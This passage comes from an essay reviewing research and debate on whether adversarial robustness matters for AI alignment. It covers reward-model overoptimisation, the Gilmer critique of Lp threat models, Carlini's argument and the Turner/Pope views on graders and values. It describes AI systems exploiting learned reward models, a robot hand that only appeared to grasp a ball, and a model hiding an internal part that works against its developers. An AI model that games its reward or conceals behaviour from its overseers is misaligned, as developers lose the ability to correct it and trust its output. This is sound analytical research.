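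This does not show that Gleave was right, for three reasons. Greenblatt's argument was about fresh feedback, but Aouad and colleagues collected all their comparisons in advance, from the original model's answers, and left fresh feedback to future work. Some of the slowness is also unrelated to exploitation, because even a perfect judge who picks the best of n random answers gains only in proportion to √(ln n). Finally, their proof assumes the failure to generalise that Gleave feared, because it treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to that of any other, so a comparison provides no information about answers outside it. Real reward models can generalise, yet theirs followed the same curve, so the result is a good reason not to rely on a single batch of feedback, however large.

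Greenblatt also mentioned direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and thought it should remove the problem entirely for ordinary RLHF. Gleave suspected that the exploitation would become implicit rather than disappear, and suggested a study like Gao's to test this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports Gleave's suspicion. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods.

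### Whether exploitation is dangerous

Greenblatt expected that if a main model exploited its reward model for a while, it would produce poor output that developers would notice early and want to fix. Gleave's main concern was that even briefly rewarding bad behaviour might create a part of the model that works against its developers. Later corrections might then train that part to stay hidden instead of removing it.

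Wolf and colleagues found that main models often failed to recover from early overoptimisation when they continued from the previous round. Restarting each round from the original model was more reliable. The effects of exploitation can therefore outlast the flaw that caused them. In this experiment, however, the lasting effect was low-quality text, and nothing suggests that the models were hiding anything.

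In a later exchange, Gleave mostly agreed that for ordinary RLHF the problem comes down to the amount of data. At worst, he wrote, the main model would move from one exploit to the next and be useless but probably not dangerous. He still disagreed about scalable oversight, where the work is too complex for people to judge unaided. Greenblatt thought the same reply applied there, but that reply relies on someone noticing the exploit, and a person who cannot tell good work from bad will not correct it.

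This has already happened with a simple task. In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it. The experiments on reward models cannot test for this kind of failure, because they treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work.

Gleave suggested that a helper might learn to answer "I don't know" to suspicious inputs, which would then go to a more careful process. Flagging these inputs should be easier than judging them correctly. But the helper would still have to detect adversarial inputs, and the detectors built for image classifiers did badly once attackers knew about them.

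### Incompetence and tolerable errors

The FAR AI team conceded that in most known adversarial examples, the system seems to have misunderstood something basic, and that such a system is probably not capable enough to threaten humanity. They agreed that this is a reason to expect transformative AI later than they otherwise would. But the threat they described comes from the main system, which could be very capable even if the helper model used to train it is not. Attack methods are often much simpler than the networks they defeat, so the main system might learn to exploit its helper long before it can do anything else dangerous.

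They also conceded that small errors may not matter. They imagined a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for reaching the destination, −10 for crashing and, by mistake, 3 for circling the block whenever the car sees certain stickers on road signs. A car trained on these scores will circle the block if someone puts up the stickers, but it will not crash. The reward model has an adversarial example but is still safe, because the error does not reward a catastrophe. If the model mistakenly gave 4 points to some rare type of crash, the car would learn to seek out that crash.

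Alignment therefore requires only that a helper never score a catastrophic action above an acceptable one, which is much less than general robustness. Nobody has shown how much easier this is to achieve. Gleave and colleagues suspected that it is not much easier, because they expected that a solution to reward exploitation could be adapted to many other robustness problems, which researchers had already failed to solve. This is plausible for a reward model that must withstand unlimited optimisation, but less convincing for one that developers retrain often and never optimise against very strongly.

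### Living with vulnerable helpers

Because they thought robustness was probably intractable, Gleave and colleagues preferred what they called fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when the helpers are exploitable. They compared it to computer security, where engineers fix the holes they find but also limit what any one program can do, so that a hole nobody has found causes less damage. They made several suggestions:

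- Developers can keep auditing tools away from the main system, so that it cannot query them, and never train on their results.
- They can use several helpers of different kinds and treat an alarm from any one of them as a warning. This is weaker than it sounds, because an input that fools one model often fools others.
- They can start from imitation learning and add only a limited amount of optimisation, for instance with a penalty on KL divergence.
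- They can return the main system to an earlier checkpoint whenever the overseer improves, then train it again. The overseer then only has to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly, and a large difference between the two runs may reveal an exploit.

Later experiments give some idea of the drawbacks. Restarting worked in Wolf and colleagues' study, which supports the last suggestion, but it also limited how far the main model could improve. Limiting optimisation has a similar drawback. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. It prevented some of the damage, but at any given distance from the original model, the answers were no better than without it. Gleave proposed measuring how much more training the checkpoint method needs than ordinary RLHF, as an estimate of the efficiency lost by working with helpers that are not robust.

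## The view that small-perturbation robustness is the wrong comparison

Yudkowsky and the FAR AI team took the long struggle to defend image classifiers against slightly altered images as evidence about much larger problems. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues argued that this struggle was poor evidence even about the classifiers' security. They examined papers that proposed defences against small changes, many of which called such changes a serious security threat, and found that more than fifty used the same rules. The attacker receives a random image from the dataset, may change it by at most ε in some Lp norm, and wins if the model mislabels the result. They knew of no real attacker bound by those rules. If they were right, unsolved Lp robustness shows little about security, and it should show even less about alignment, which differs from this setup in more ways.

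### What real attackers may change

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers into five kinds according to what they can submit to the system.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so little that a person cannot tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to escape a copyright filter |
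| Non-suspicious input | Any input that seems genuine to a person | A television advertisement carries a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that delivers a certain content or does a certain job | A spammer composes an advertisement that gets past the filter |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

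Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing case. People watching a pirated match are on the attacker's side, so they will put up with an obvious change to the video. The author of a malicious program needs it to run, and does not care whether it resembles some harmless program. Subtlety often helps because it makes an attack easier to deny and may let it work for longer, but an attacker who cannot manage it can still make a cruder change or start from a different image.

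In *Alignment Newsletter #28* (Shah, 2018), published that October, a contributor named Dan H summarised the paper and suggested a possible exception. People might alter their own Facebook photographs to defeat face detection while keeping them normal-looking to friends, though a faintly visible change would probably do. Dan H called the paper a favourite of the year and a good answer to talk of "doom", but still saw some value in Lp robustness as a simplified problem to work on before a more realistic one.

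### The knocked-over stop sign

The story researchers told most often to justify this work was of an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether someone who wanted to cause a crash would bother. The attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats every classifier. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that need a sign have none, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A car that can do so is in much less danger from an altered sign.

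Other common stories had the same weakness. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can coat the number plate with a spray that overexposes photographs. A cheque forger gains little by fooling the machine that reads the amount, because the bank will reverse the payment once a teller looks at the cheque.

In an even simpler method, the "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images makes this easier. In Bunzel's ImageNet figures, the most robust model classifies 78.8% of unaltered photographs correctly, and the best ordinary model 91.0%. At those rates, an attacker who submits random photographs would need about five tries on average against the robust model and eleven against the ordinary one.

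Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with this part and said so in the paper. He thought that the number of errors matters less than how easily and reliably an attacker can find them. The fast gradient sign method uses a vanishingly small share of all possible images, yet it fools most undefended models almost every time. He proposed choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Let p be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. A robust model is the better choice when

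p × (accuracy gained on attacked inputs) > (1 − p) × (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs).

The robust ImageNet model scores 62.1% under attack. If attacks always fool the ordinary model, the robust one gains 62.1 points on attacked inputs and loses 12.2 points on the rest, so it is better when p, the share of inputs attacked, exceeds about 16%. Few cameras face attacks that often, but a reward model does, because every answer it scores during training comes from a system being trained to score higher. Goodfellow's rule therefore makes robustness look more valuable for helper models such as reward models than for most products.

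Evidence from working systems supports the main point about realism. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes what the team learned from full access to deployed systems with millions of users. Ivan Evtimov had earlier helped to design stickers that made classifiers misread stop signs, so he took such attacks seriously, but the team concluded that simpler attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Many weaknesses came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and improving each model would not have fixed them. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system, so the team suggested cutting off anyone who submits several suspicious inputs. This is the experience of one organisation, but few academic studies of adversarial examples had comparable access.

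### What the usual score measures

Gilmer and colleagues stressed that robust accuracy is an average over test images, not a worst-case guarantee. If a model's robust accuracy is 99.9%, one test image in a thousand can still be changed within the allowed limit so that the model misclassifies it. An attacker who must start from a random image will nearly always fail, but one who can choose the image can search through a few thousand in private and submit one that works.

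The Lp norms are also a poor guide to what people see. Gilmer and colleagues gave the example of shifting a whole image by one pixel, which a person would barely notice but which is a large change in any Lp norm for most images. The arithmetic is easy for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels that shows a black square, 100 pixels wide, on a white background. Three quite different changes have an L2 size of about 24:

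- moving the square one pixel to the right, which reverses 200 pixels along its edges
- fading the picture slightly, so that black and white each move 16 brightness steps towards grey
- painting a black patch of 14 by 14 pixels on the white background

A person would probably miss the shift, might notice the fading and would see the patch at once. On a picture of a speed-limit sign, a patch that size could turn a 3 into an 8, which would change the correct label. No limit ε can rule out such a patch and still allow the harmless shift.

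Gilmer and colleagues then tested whether robustness within the limit extends to changes outside it. They took the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3 despite many attempts, and let an attacker change the background without limit, but not the digit or the pixels next to it. A person could still read every digit, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, typically found an error within about six tries, without access to the network's parameters or training data.

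This does not contradict the original claim, since the changes were far larger than those the network was trained to resist, but it does undermine a hope behind the whole line of research. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended Lp robustness in their 2014 paper as a toy problem that would be easy to score and whose solution might carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions optimized the score directly and did not seem to carry over.

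### From security to alignment

Gilmer and colleagues were writing about security. Applying their criticism to alignment takes four further claims.

1. Alignment has no natural starting image. The Lp game begins with a photograph from the dataset. Alignment concerns what a system does in any situation it meets or brings about, and most of these are not slightly altered copies of a training example.
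2. It has no ε. A small change can ruin a plan, so no distance limit guarantees that two similar situations call for the same action.
3. It has no fixed label. Without a distance limit to carry the original label over, someone has to judge each new case.
4. The failures people fear are choices of goal, not misread inputs.

The claims about starting images, distances and labels are a reconstruction that extends the security argument to alignment. The claim about goals is easier to attribute. It follows Christiano's February 2018 distinction between benign and malign failures. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) described "competent errors", such as an automated assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. It also advised researchers not to concentrate too heavily on Lp robustness or any other single simplification.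 But it discussed competent errors under the heading of robustness, so it treated the Lp problem as too narrow a version of the right subject, not as the wrong subject.

After 2023, the commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* and researchers who study chatbots were more explicit about the missing distance limit and label. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that a chatbot should never produce harmful text whatever the input, so no distance limit makes sense, and that "harmful" has no formal definition.

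Only the claim about goals is reassuring. Alignment has no starting point, distance or label, which makes it harder to define and test than image classification. These differences make the results on images less informative about alignment, but don't make alignment look easier.

### Goodhart's law

Gilmer and colleagues also gave the best-known reason to think that the two problems are related. They called adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once someone makes it a target. Hendrycks and colleagues repeat a popular illustration, the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras and found that people had started to breed them.

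The connection to AI was already familiar in the alignment field. In a 2017 comment on the website Arbital, *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, Sören Mind considered an AI that uses a neural network to estimate how well a state of the world satisfies some high-level goal. If the AI then looks for states that maximise the estimate, it faces the standard problem of adversarial examples. Four years later, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that developers should make learned reward functions adversarially robust and regularly test them for errors that another system could exploit.

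If this is right, the example of the knocked-over stop sign does not matter much, because a system in training does not have a choice between attacking the classifier and causing harm in some easier way. Its attacks also don't have to be subtle.

But Goodhart's law involves a different search from the one in the Lp game. An attacker on an image classifier looks for the most damaging allowed change to a given image. A system that chooses among plans by a learned score solves

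max over x of [V(x) + e(x)],

where V(x) is the true value of plan x and e(x) is the error in its score. This search has no starting point and no limit, and it does not look for errors as such. Some people in the alignment field thought that the analogy was weak for this reason. A system that maximises a score may well settle on a plan that really is good.

As in FAR AI's example of the self-driving car, errors in the score lead to a bad choice only if they make a bad option outrank the good ones. The outcome depends on the largest overestimates among all reachable plans, which robust accuracy near test images does not measure. Goodhart's law is therefore a good reason to worry about learned scores under heavy optimisation, but the experiments on reward models test that worry much more directly than any image benchmark.

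### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest without the distance limit, which would test whether robustness was still out of reach once the limit was removed. The contest's rules came much closer to requiring a worst-case guarantee than the usual rules did. Christiano and Goodfellow were both co-authors.

A defender submits a model that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle", or declines to answer. It must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs, so it cannot win by always declining, but it may decline to answer on any image an attacker sends. Attackers have full access to the model and may submit any image. A single image defeats the defence if at least three human judges all agree that it plainly shows a bird and the model answers "bicycle", or the reverse. The first defence to survive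 for 90 days would receive half of the prize money.

Brown and colleagues calculated how small a share of possible images the Lp game covers. A greyscale image of 229 by 229 pixels has 52,441 values, each with 256 possible levels, and an L∞ limit of 16 steps restricts each value to about 32 of those levels. Together, the neighbourhoods of all 40,152 ImageNet test images contain fewer than one in 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰ of the possible images. The paper gives the exponent as 4,494, but its own figures imply the larger one. Nearly all possible images are meaningless static, which makes the comparison less dramatic than it looks, but nearly all clear pictures of birds and bicycles also lie outside those neighbourhoods.

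The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that made small changes to pixels and one that rotated and shifted the image. The scoreboard in the project's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, shows that an ordinary network got 1.6% and 4.0% right under the two pixel attacks. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all three.

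That result is weak evidence about unrestricted attacks. Brown and colleagues had warned that uninteresting defences could beat the warm-up, and gave an example of one that stopped both pixel attacks by adding random noise to the image and hiding the model's confidence. The real test was to be the open contest, which would have shown whether any model could go 90 days without a confident mistake on the bird-or-bicycle task, but it seems never to have started. In late 2025 the repository still described the organisers as checking the 2019 entry and preparing to launch. A separate competition, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), also allowed large and visible changes, on the grounds that real attackers need not keep theirs small.

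### Carlini's argument from the easier problem

Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break many of the defences and design the contest, accepted that nobody is going to attack a photograph of a cat to make it look like guacamole, but he still thought his field's record was bad news for alignment. In a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said that the field had produced more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on a problem any five-year-old can solve. He thought alignment researchers had a harder problem and perhaps less time to solve it.

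Carlini's reasons concern testing as much as robustness. When attacking an image classifier, the attacker knows exactly what counts as success and can search for it with the same gradient method that trained the network. Even so, published evaluations go badly wrong. Carlini showed this with a defence from a leading security conference. Its designers' attack had made the classifier more accurate, so he reversed the direction of the search by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. In alignment, nobody can write down a formula that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. He feared that people would propose defences that nobody could properly check.

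He also answered the objection that alignment may involve no attacker. If someone trying to make a model fail cannot do it, the model is unlikely to fail that way by accident.

Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini, made a similar argument about the security of language models. They called Lp robustness a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness in general, and saw little hope of solving broad, vague problems if researchers cannot make progress on narrow, formal ones. They also considered the reply that stopping a chatbot from ever giving certain information might be simpler than classifying images, because the chatbot only has to avoid one kind of output, whereas a classifier must label every image correctly. They doubted this, since a user can split a dangerous question into several harmless ones.

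### Whether the easier problem is part of the harder one

The argument is valid if any solution to the harder problem would also solve the easier one. The harder problem is then at least as difficult, so failing to solve the easier one means failing to solve both. Otherwise, "easier" only means smaller or simpler to state, and a small problem can be harder to solve than a large one that allows more workarounds.

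A classifier that must label every image correctly, however an attacker has altered it, has to be robust to small changes, because the attacker may make those too. This requirement is weaker in the bird-or-bicycle contest, where a model may decline to answer on an altered image. Declining may not help much in practice, since informed attackers easily got past the 2017 detectors of altered images.

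A self-driving car that slows down at every junction on its map and watches for crossing traffic can be safe even if its sign classifier is easy to fool. Its designers can therefore make the whole car safe without solving what sounds like a smaller problem, reading one sign reliably.

Some alignment problems require something very like adversarial robustness, and others do not. A reward model needs it if it has to judge camera images while a capable system controls what the camera sees and optimises hard against the score. Christiano's guarantee against malign failure does not require it, since a system can misread a photograph and still meet the guarantee. Research on image classifiers shows that one demanding property is hard to secure on every nearby input, but it cannot show whether a different and perhaps easier property would be equally hard.

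Even if alignment does not include Lp robustness, a weaker form of Carlini's argument survives. A field that struggled for a decade with a precise, easily scored problem may also struggle with a vague one. How worrying this is depends on why the field struggled. Carlini allowed that the problem may have been too hard, since the attacker has complete access to the model and can change any pixel. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* puts much of the blame on research habits, especially pursuing better scores without rigorous standard tests. Such habits could easily carry over to alignment, but researchers can correct them, and they are not evidence that learned systems are impossible to secure.

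Carlini urged his audience to choose a version of alignment that is not a "strict superset" of the image problem, and said that there were many ways to try.

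## The view that an aligned system can have many adversarial examples

Carlini urged alignment researchers to find a version of their problem that does not contain the image problem. Two years earlier, the alignment researcher Alex Turner had argued that such a version exists. Turner accepted the pessimistic reading of the robustness record, and was fairly sure that nobody would find a way of scoring plans that a capable search could not fool. He concluded that developers should stop designing systems that need such a scoring method, not that alignment is close to hopeless.

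### Wanting a high score and wanting the thing itself

Turner's criticism, written partly with Garrett Baker, concerns designs in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" scores them. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, a toy goal much simpler than human values. If the actor's only aim is the highest score the grader can give, it has no reason to prefer making diamonds to exploiting a mistake in the grader that also produces a high score. An agent with no separate grader has the same problem if it scores every possible plan by a fixed formula and picks the one with the highest score.

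Turner did not think a simpler goal would help. He considered the goals of petting dogs, planting flowers and playing tic-tac-toe, and in each case expected a superintelligent actor with a large space of real-world plans to exploit the grader. He took this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the actor-grader design and not from the complexity of human values.

His alternative is an agent whose own values guide which plans it considers. He illustrated the difference with a story about a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. In one version the boy cares about working hard and behaving well, and in the other he cares only about doing what she would rate as hard work and good behaviour. At first nobody can tell the two boys apart. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously overrates any plan that keeps her son near him, so the boy who cares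 about ratings starts spending more time around the gym. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover some scribbles on a blackboard that make his mental model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The boy who cares about hard work would gain nothing from the scribbles, because he isn't looking for errors in his mother's judgement. He could still turn out badly if his values were wrong.

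Turner later clarified that he did not object to scoring plans as such. Someone can safely think of five ways to spend a day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. This becomes dangerous if his only goal in life is to find the plan that his sense of fun would rate highest.

Turner used "values" to mean a large collection of small influences on decisions, each active in certain circumstances. A person who likes candy might reach for it on seeing it, plan to get some when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. Without the salivating, the person would still like candy. Values of this kind can also fail badly in some situations. Turner described a man who is kind to his wife everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. The house is in effect an adversarial example for his kindness. If he knows this about himself and is somewhere else, he will stay away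 from the house, though he is no more robust to it. His wife might reasonably want a stronger guarantee, as would anyone who depended on an AI with a similar flaw.

### A billion plans or ten

How much a grader's mistakes matter depends on how many plans it grades. Suppose a grader scores plans out of 100 and is exactly right except on one plan in a million, which is worthless but gets full marks.

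- A search through a billion plans meets about 1,000 of these mistakes. If only one plan in a billion truly deserves full marks, the search also finds about one of those. Choosing at random among the plans with full marks, it picks a worthless one about 99.9% of the time.
- An agent that thinks of ten ordinary plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting a mistake at all.

The grader is the same in both cases, but the outcome changes with the amount of searching and the rarity of good plans. If one plan in a thousand deserved full marks, the large search would find a million good plans along with its 1,000 mistakes, and would choose badly only 0.1% of the time. Heavy search is therefore most dangerous on very hard tasks, where developers most want to use it.

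If the modest agent makes 100 decisions a day, it considers 1,000 plans a day and will still misjudge a plan about once every 1,000 days, and it will probably choose that plan. A million copies would together misjudge about 1,000 plans a day. Nothing would select for the most harmful mistakes, so the damage depends on what a typical mistake does. A worst-case guarantee is unnecessary if a typical mistake wastes an afternoon, but if it can be irreversible, a million copies making ordinary decisions are enough to cause a catastrophe.

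Statisticians call the underlying effect the optimizer's curse, in which whoever picks the highest of many estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Turner agreed that no agent can escape it completely, but thought that its strength varies enormously. For example, if he is grumpy while considering one of three research projects, he may wrongly reject it, but he doesn't expect the error to kill him.

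Turner also thought that a capable agent would steer its search away from plans that might fool it. An AI that wants diamonds could consider simulating a hostile superintelligence, which might then persuade it that running the simulation makes a great many diamonds. Before working through that plan in detail, the AI can predict that the plan would lead to fewer diamonds, and go back to improving its method of synthesis. Vivek Hebbar, commenting on Turner's work, put the idea more formally. In his version, E is the agent's fallible estimate of how good a plan is, and U is the true quantity being estimated. The agent uses E to rate the plan "search as widely as possible for whatever E rates highest". If it knows that E has adversarial examples, it expects the search to find one and lead to a low U, so it gives the plan a low rating. Turner liked the argument, though he doubted that people have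 any such U behind their many small motives.

Turner's rough program for such an agent is less reassuring, because it searches in much the same way as an iterated attack on an image classifier. It starts with the plan of doing nothing, generates five possible changes, accepts the first that leads to more predicted diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. It would avoid adversarial plans only if it proposed ordinary changes, or if the agent noticed where the steps were leading. Turner said the program left a lot out, and he had no experiment showing that either safeguard works.

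### Training without an opponent

Quintin Pope, who had developed this account of values with Turner, applied it to Yudkowsky's arguments in March 2023. Yudkowsky had just said on a podcast that AI was nearly certain to end humanity, while Pope put the chance at about 5%.

One of their disagreements was over "security mindset", the habit of assuming that someone clever will find every flaw. Pope thought it suited computer security but not the task of giving an AI good values, because training has no adversary trying to defeat the developer. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, since attackers switch to whatever still works, but an alignment method that produces good values 99% of the time does not degrade this way, because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat it. Pope considered such a method close to a full solution, and suggested that developers could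 train several models and have them check one another. Those checks would be weaker if the models tended to fail in the same cases, as image classifiers often do.

Pope also argued that alignment cannot require perfect robustness, because people don't have it. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion would make anyone act badly, but that does not make everyone unaligned. In his view, alignment depends on whether a person or an AI moves towards such situations or away from them. Users could trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules, but ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards the tricks that worked on it. He thought it would be far easier to build an AI that wants to avoid adversarial inputs than one that is immune to them.

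His evidence that models already had such a preference was thin. He gave GPT-4 an imaginary scenario involving adversarial inputs and hospital cameras. In about 20% of runs, it answered that it could not control cameras. In the rest, it switched them off about half the time and almost always answered that it would alert the staff. Pope had adjusted the scenario to get past the answer that it could not control cameras, and a model's answers about an imaginary scenario are a poor guide to how it would behave in a real hospital.

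Matthew Gray, replying to Pope, agreed that a loss function and a set of training data are not adversaries. But Gray argued that the model they produce might be one, and thought that most choices of loss function and data would produce a misaligned model. Developers would then need security mindset before training began, to choose the loss function and data well. Pope had already answered part of this by pointing out that a misaligned AI nobody has built cannot interfere with the research meant to prevent it. That is true, but it does not address how often training produces such an AI, which was the main point of disagreement between Gray and Pope. Experiments on altered images do not measure that frequency.

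### Drawing a face and searching for one

Turner and Pope both assume that training can initially give an agent roughly the right values. Some of the optimism about this comes from an argument about images of faces. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile. If a designer left out just one part of it, such as boredom, the AI's ideal future might be a single perfect moment repeated endlessly. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet image generators do not leave out noses. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might make the same kind of mistake. A network trained on many examples makes smaller errors of a different kind. The eight computer-generated faces Grace showed, which were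 not cherry-picked, all looked normal, though she remembered once seeing one made of neon green goo. She thought that if AI learned her values as well as it learns faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

Nate Soares of MIRI was unimpressed, and wrote "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". An agent pursuing a goal looks for extreme cases rather than typical ones, and an image optimized to get the highest possible "face" score from a classifier may look nothing like a face.

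Much of the argument that followed was about whether this test was fair. An image generator draws samples by turning lists of random numbers into pictures that resemble its training photographs. However often it runs, it does not optimize a picture to be more face-like than a photograph. One researcher set all the random numbers to zero, their most probable value, and got an ordinary human face. Soares's critics concluded that his test described something nobody does with these models.

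His defenders replied that it is a mistake to look at a typical sample. Someone who wants an excellent essay does not want the most probable one, which might be a single word repeated down the page. Getting something better than typical means optimizing for a score, so errors in the score matter. They gave the example of a GAN, the type of generator behind Grace's pictures. If developers stopped training the network that judges the pictures, the network that draws them would eventually exploit a defect in the judge. Grace's supporters asked why anyone would stop training it. Her critics answered that a learned measure of human values is in the same position once people stop supplying new labels.

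One compromise is to maximise the score while penalising pictures that look unlike the training data. This works well for faces because good faces are typical ones. One critic predicted that it would fail for a generator trained on every kind of image except faces, even with a good face classifier to guide it. Plans for doing something new may be more like that case.

Turner thought that both sides had the wrong picture of an agent. People who want friends do not look for whatever would most strongly trigger their sense of "potential friend". An image tuned to trigger one person's face recognition would probably look monstrous. People manage despite this weakness because nothing in them is searching for such images.

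The faces are good evidence that a network can learn a complicated human concept well enough to produce ordinary examples of it, but not that a powerful search could safely maximise the concept. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes the same distinction. In a recorded conversation about Grace's essay, Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez identified another difference between faces and plans. People can judge any picture of a face at a glance, and a bad picture does no harm, so developers can find the errors and retrain. People cannot judge every plan that way, and one bad plan could do great harm.

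### How close is close enough

Grace also argued that an AI's values do not have to match a person's exactly, since people's values differ from one another's and the result is usually tolerable. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who disagreed with much of her essay, accepted this for one kind of difference. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s and V(s) the AI's learned estimate, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI picks the outcome with the highest V, then

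U(best) ≤ V(best) + ε ≤ V(chosen) + ε ≤ U(chosen) + 2ε.

The chosen outcome is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. If scores are out of 100 and ε is 1, the AI loses at most two points, however widely it searches.

However, the condition has to hold for every outcome, and a small average error does not guarantee that. The grader that is wrong about one plan in a million has an average error of at most 0.0001 points, yet a large search using it can still choose a worthless plan. The robustness record is evidence that it is hard to train a system to have small errors on every input. Keeping the average error small is much easier, but it protects only a system that does not search very hard for high scores.

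In 2023, Matthew Barnett extended the argument about faces to human values. He argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and that developers could consult its judgement directly. MIRI researchers had earlier treated producing a function that could make this distinction as a large part of the alignment problem, so Barnett thought they should admit that this part had turned out easier than they expected. Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. But Barnett's claim was that people could get a usable function, which is a separate question from what an AI would understand or want.

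The older texts give him some support. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying categories such as "good" that no set of training examples fully specifies. In the argument over Grace's faces, one commenter cited this passage as a sign that the strategic situation had changed. Another replied that timing is what matters, and doubted that an AI would fully understand goodness while developers could still change its goals.

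GPT-4's judgement has the same robustness problem as the face generator. It is good on ordinary cases, but its mistakes would matter if a system searched a billion plans for the one GPT-4 rated highest. Human judgement has the same weakness, so Barnett can fairly say that GPT-4's is about as good as that of the people it imitates. But that is good enough only if nobody uses GPT-4's judgement as the target of a very large search.

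### Where the pressure comes back

Competition may push developers towards that kind of search. One critic warned Turner that an AI that tries to maximise will beat one that doesn't, if they start with equal resources. Turner thought this was backwards, because the maximiser wastes effort defending its scoring rule against its own search. He is probably right about searching every possible plan, which no real machine could do, but less obviously right about searching a thousand plans instead of ten. In the experiments on reward models, more searching improved the answers up to a point and then made them worse, so competition would favour a good deal of search, up to that point.

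Turner anticipated a related objection, that becoming smarter is much the same as considering more options. He answered that an agent that cared about diamonds would see the danger of fooling itself and avoid it, for the same reason its designers would. His answer assumes that the agent knows where its judgement fails. Work on detectors for image classifiers suggests that recognising a particular adversarial input is very hard. But recognising a reckless way of searching could be much easier, and may be all the agent needs.

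Steven Byrnes raised a different problem. An AI that values "diamonds" as it understands the word may count something its programmers would not, and think it has had a good idea when they would say it has found a loophole. Byrnes wrote that the conflict between the programmer and the AI has only moved off-stage. Turner replied that people with different tastes are not normally hunting for each other's errors. A child who likes mochas, for example, is not searching for drinks that a parent who likes lattes will hate. He agreed that a large difference would be a problem, since an AI that wanted only paperclips would keep choosing plans that are terrible for people. Rohin Shah thought that instilling exactly the right goal was as unrealistic as building a perfect overseer. Turner answered that the goal need not be exactly right, but nobody in the exchange could say how wrong it may be before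 the AI starts to compete with people for resources.

Training also brings back some of the pressure. Turner criticized only what a finished agent wants and did not object to using a grader during training. But gradient descent can still exploit a learned reward model, whose mistakes may then become part of the agent's values. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* adds that exploitation is more likely if the main system understands its own situation. Turner held that the rewards need to be right only in the situations the agent meets, and only until it is capable enough to guide its own training. This is a much weaker requirement than being right about every possible plan, but the reward model must still meet it. Pope, who advised against rewarding AIs for bad actions, conceded that this is not easy to avoid when the reward function is learned and its makers do not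 know its exact shape.

Outside attackers are the clearest exception. Pope accepted that some users will always search for inputs that make a deployed model misbehave. A model's tendency to avoid such inputs offers little protection when someone else chooses them. The man in Turner's example can stay away from the holiday home unless an enemy can put him there. An attacker with a stolen copy of a model can try a billion inputs in private, carrying out the large search that the model itself would have avoided.

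### Which arguments it answers

Turner's objection is strongest against a central step in Yudkowsky's argument about squiggles, the claim that any flaw in a learned value will be fatal because a powerful optimiser is bound to find it. The claim holds for an agent that searches for whatever its own values score highest, but not for one that uses its values to choose what to think about. Developers might therefore build a safe system whose values have many adversarial examples, provided that those values are good enough in the situations it meets and that it does not search for those examples.

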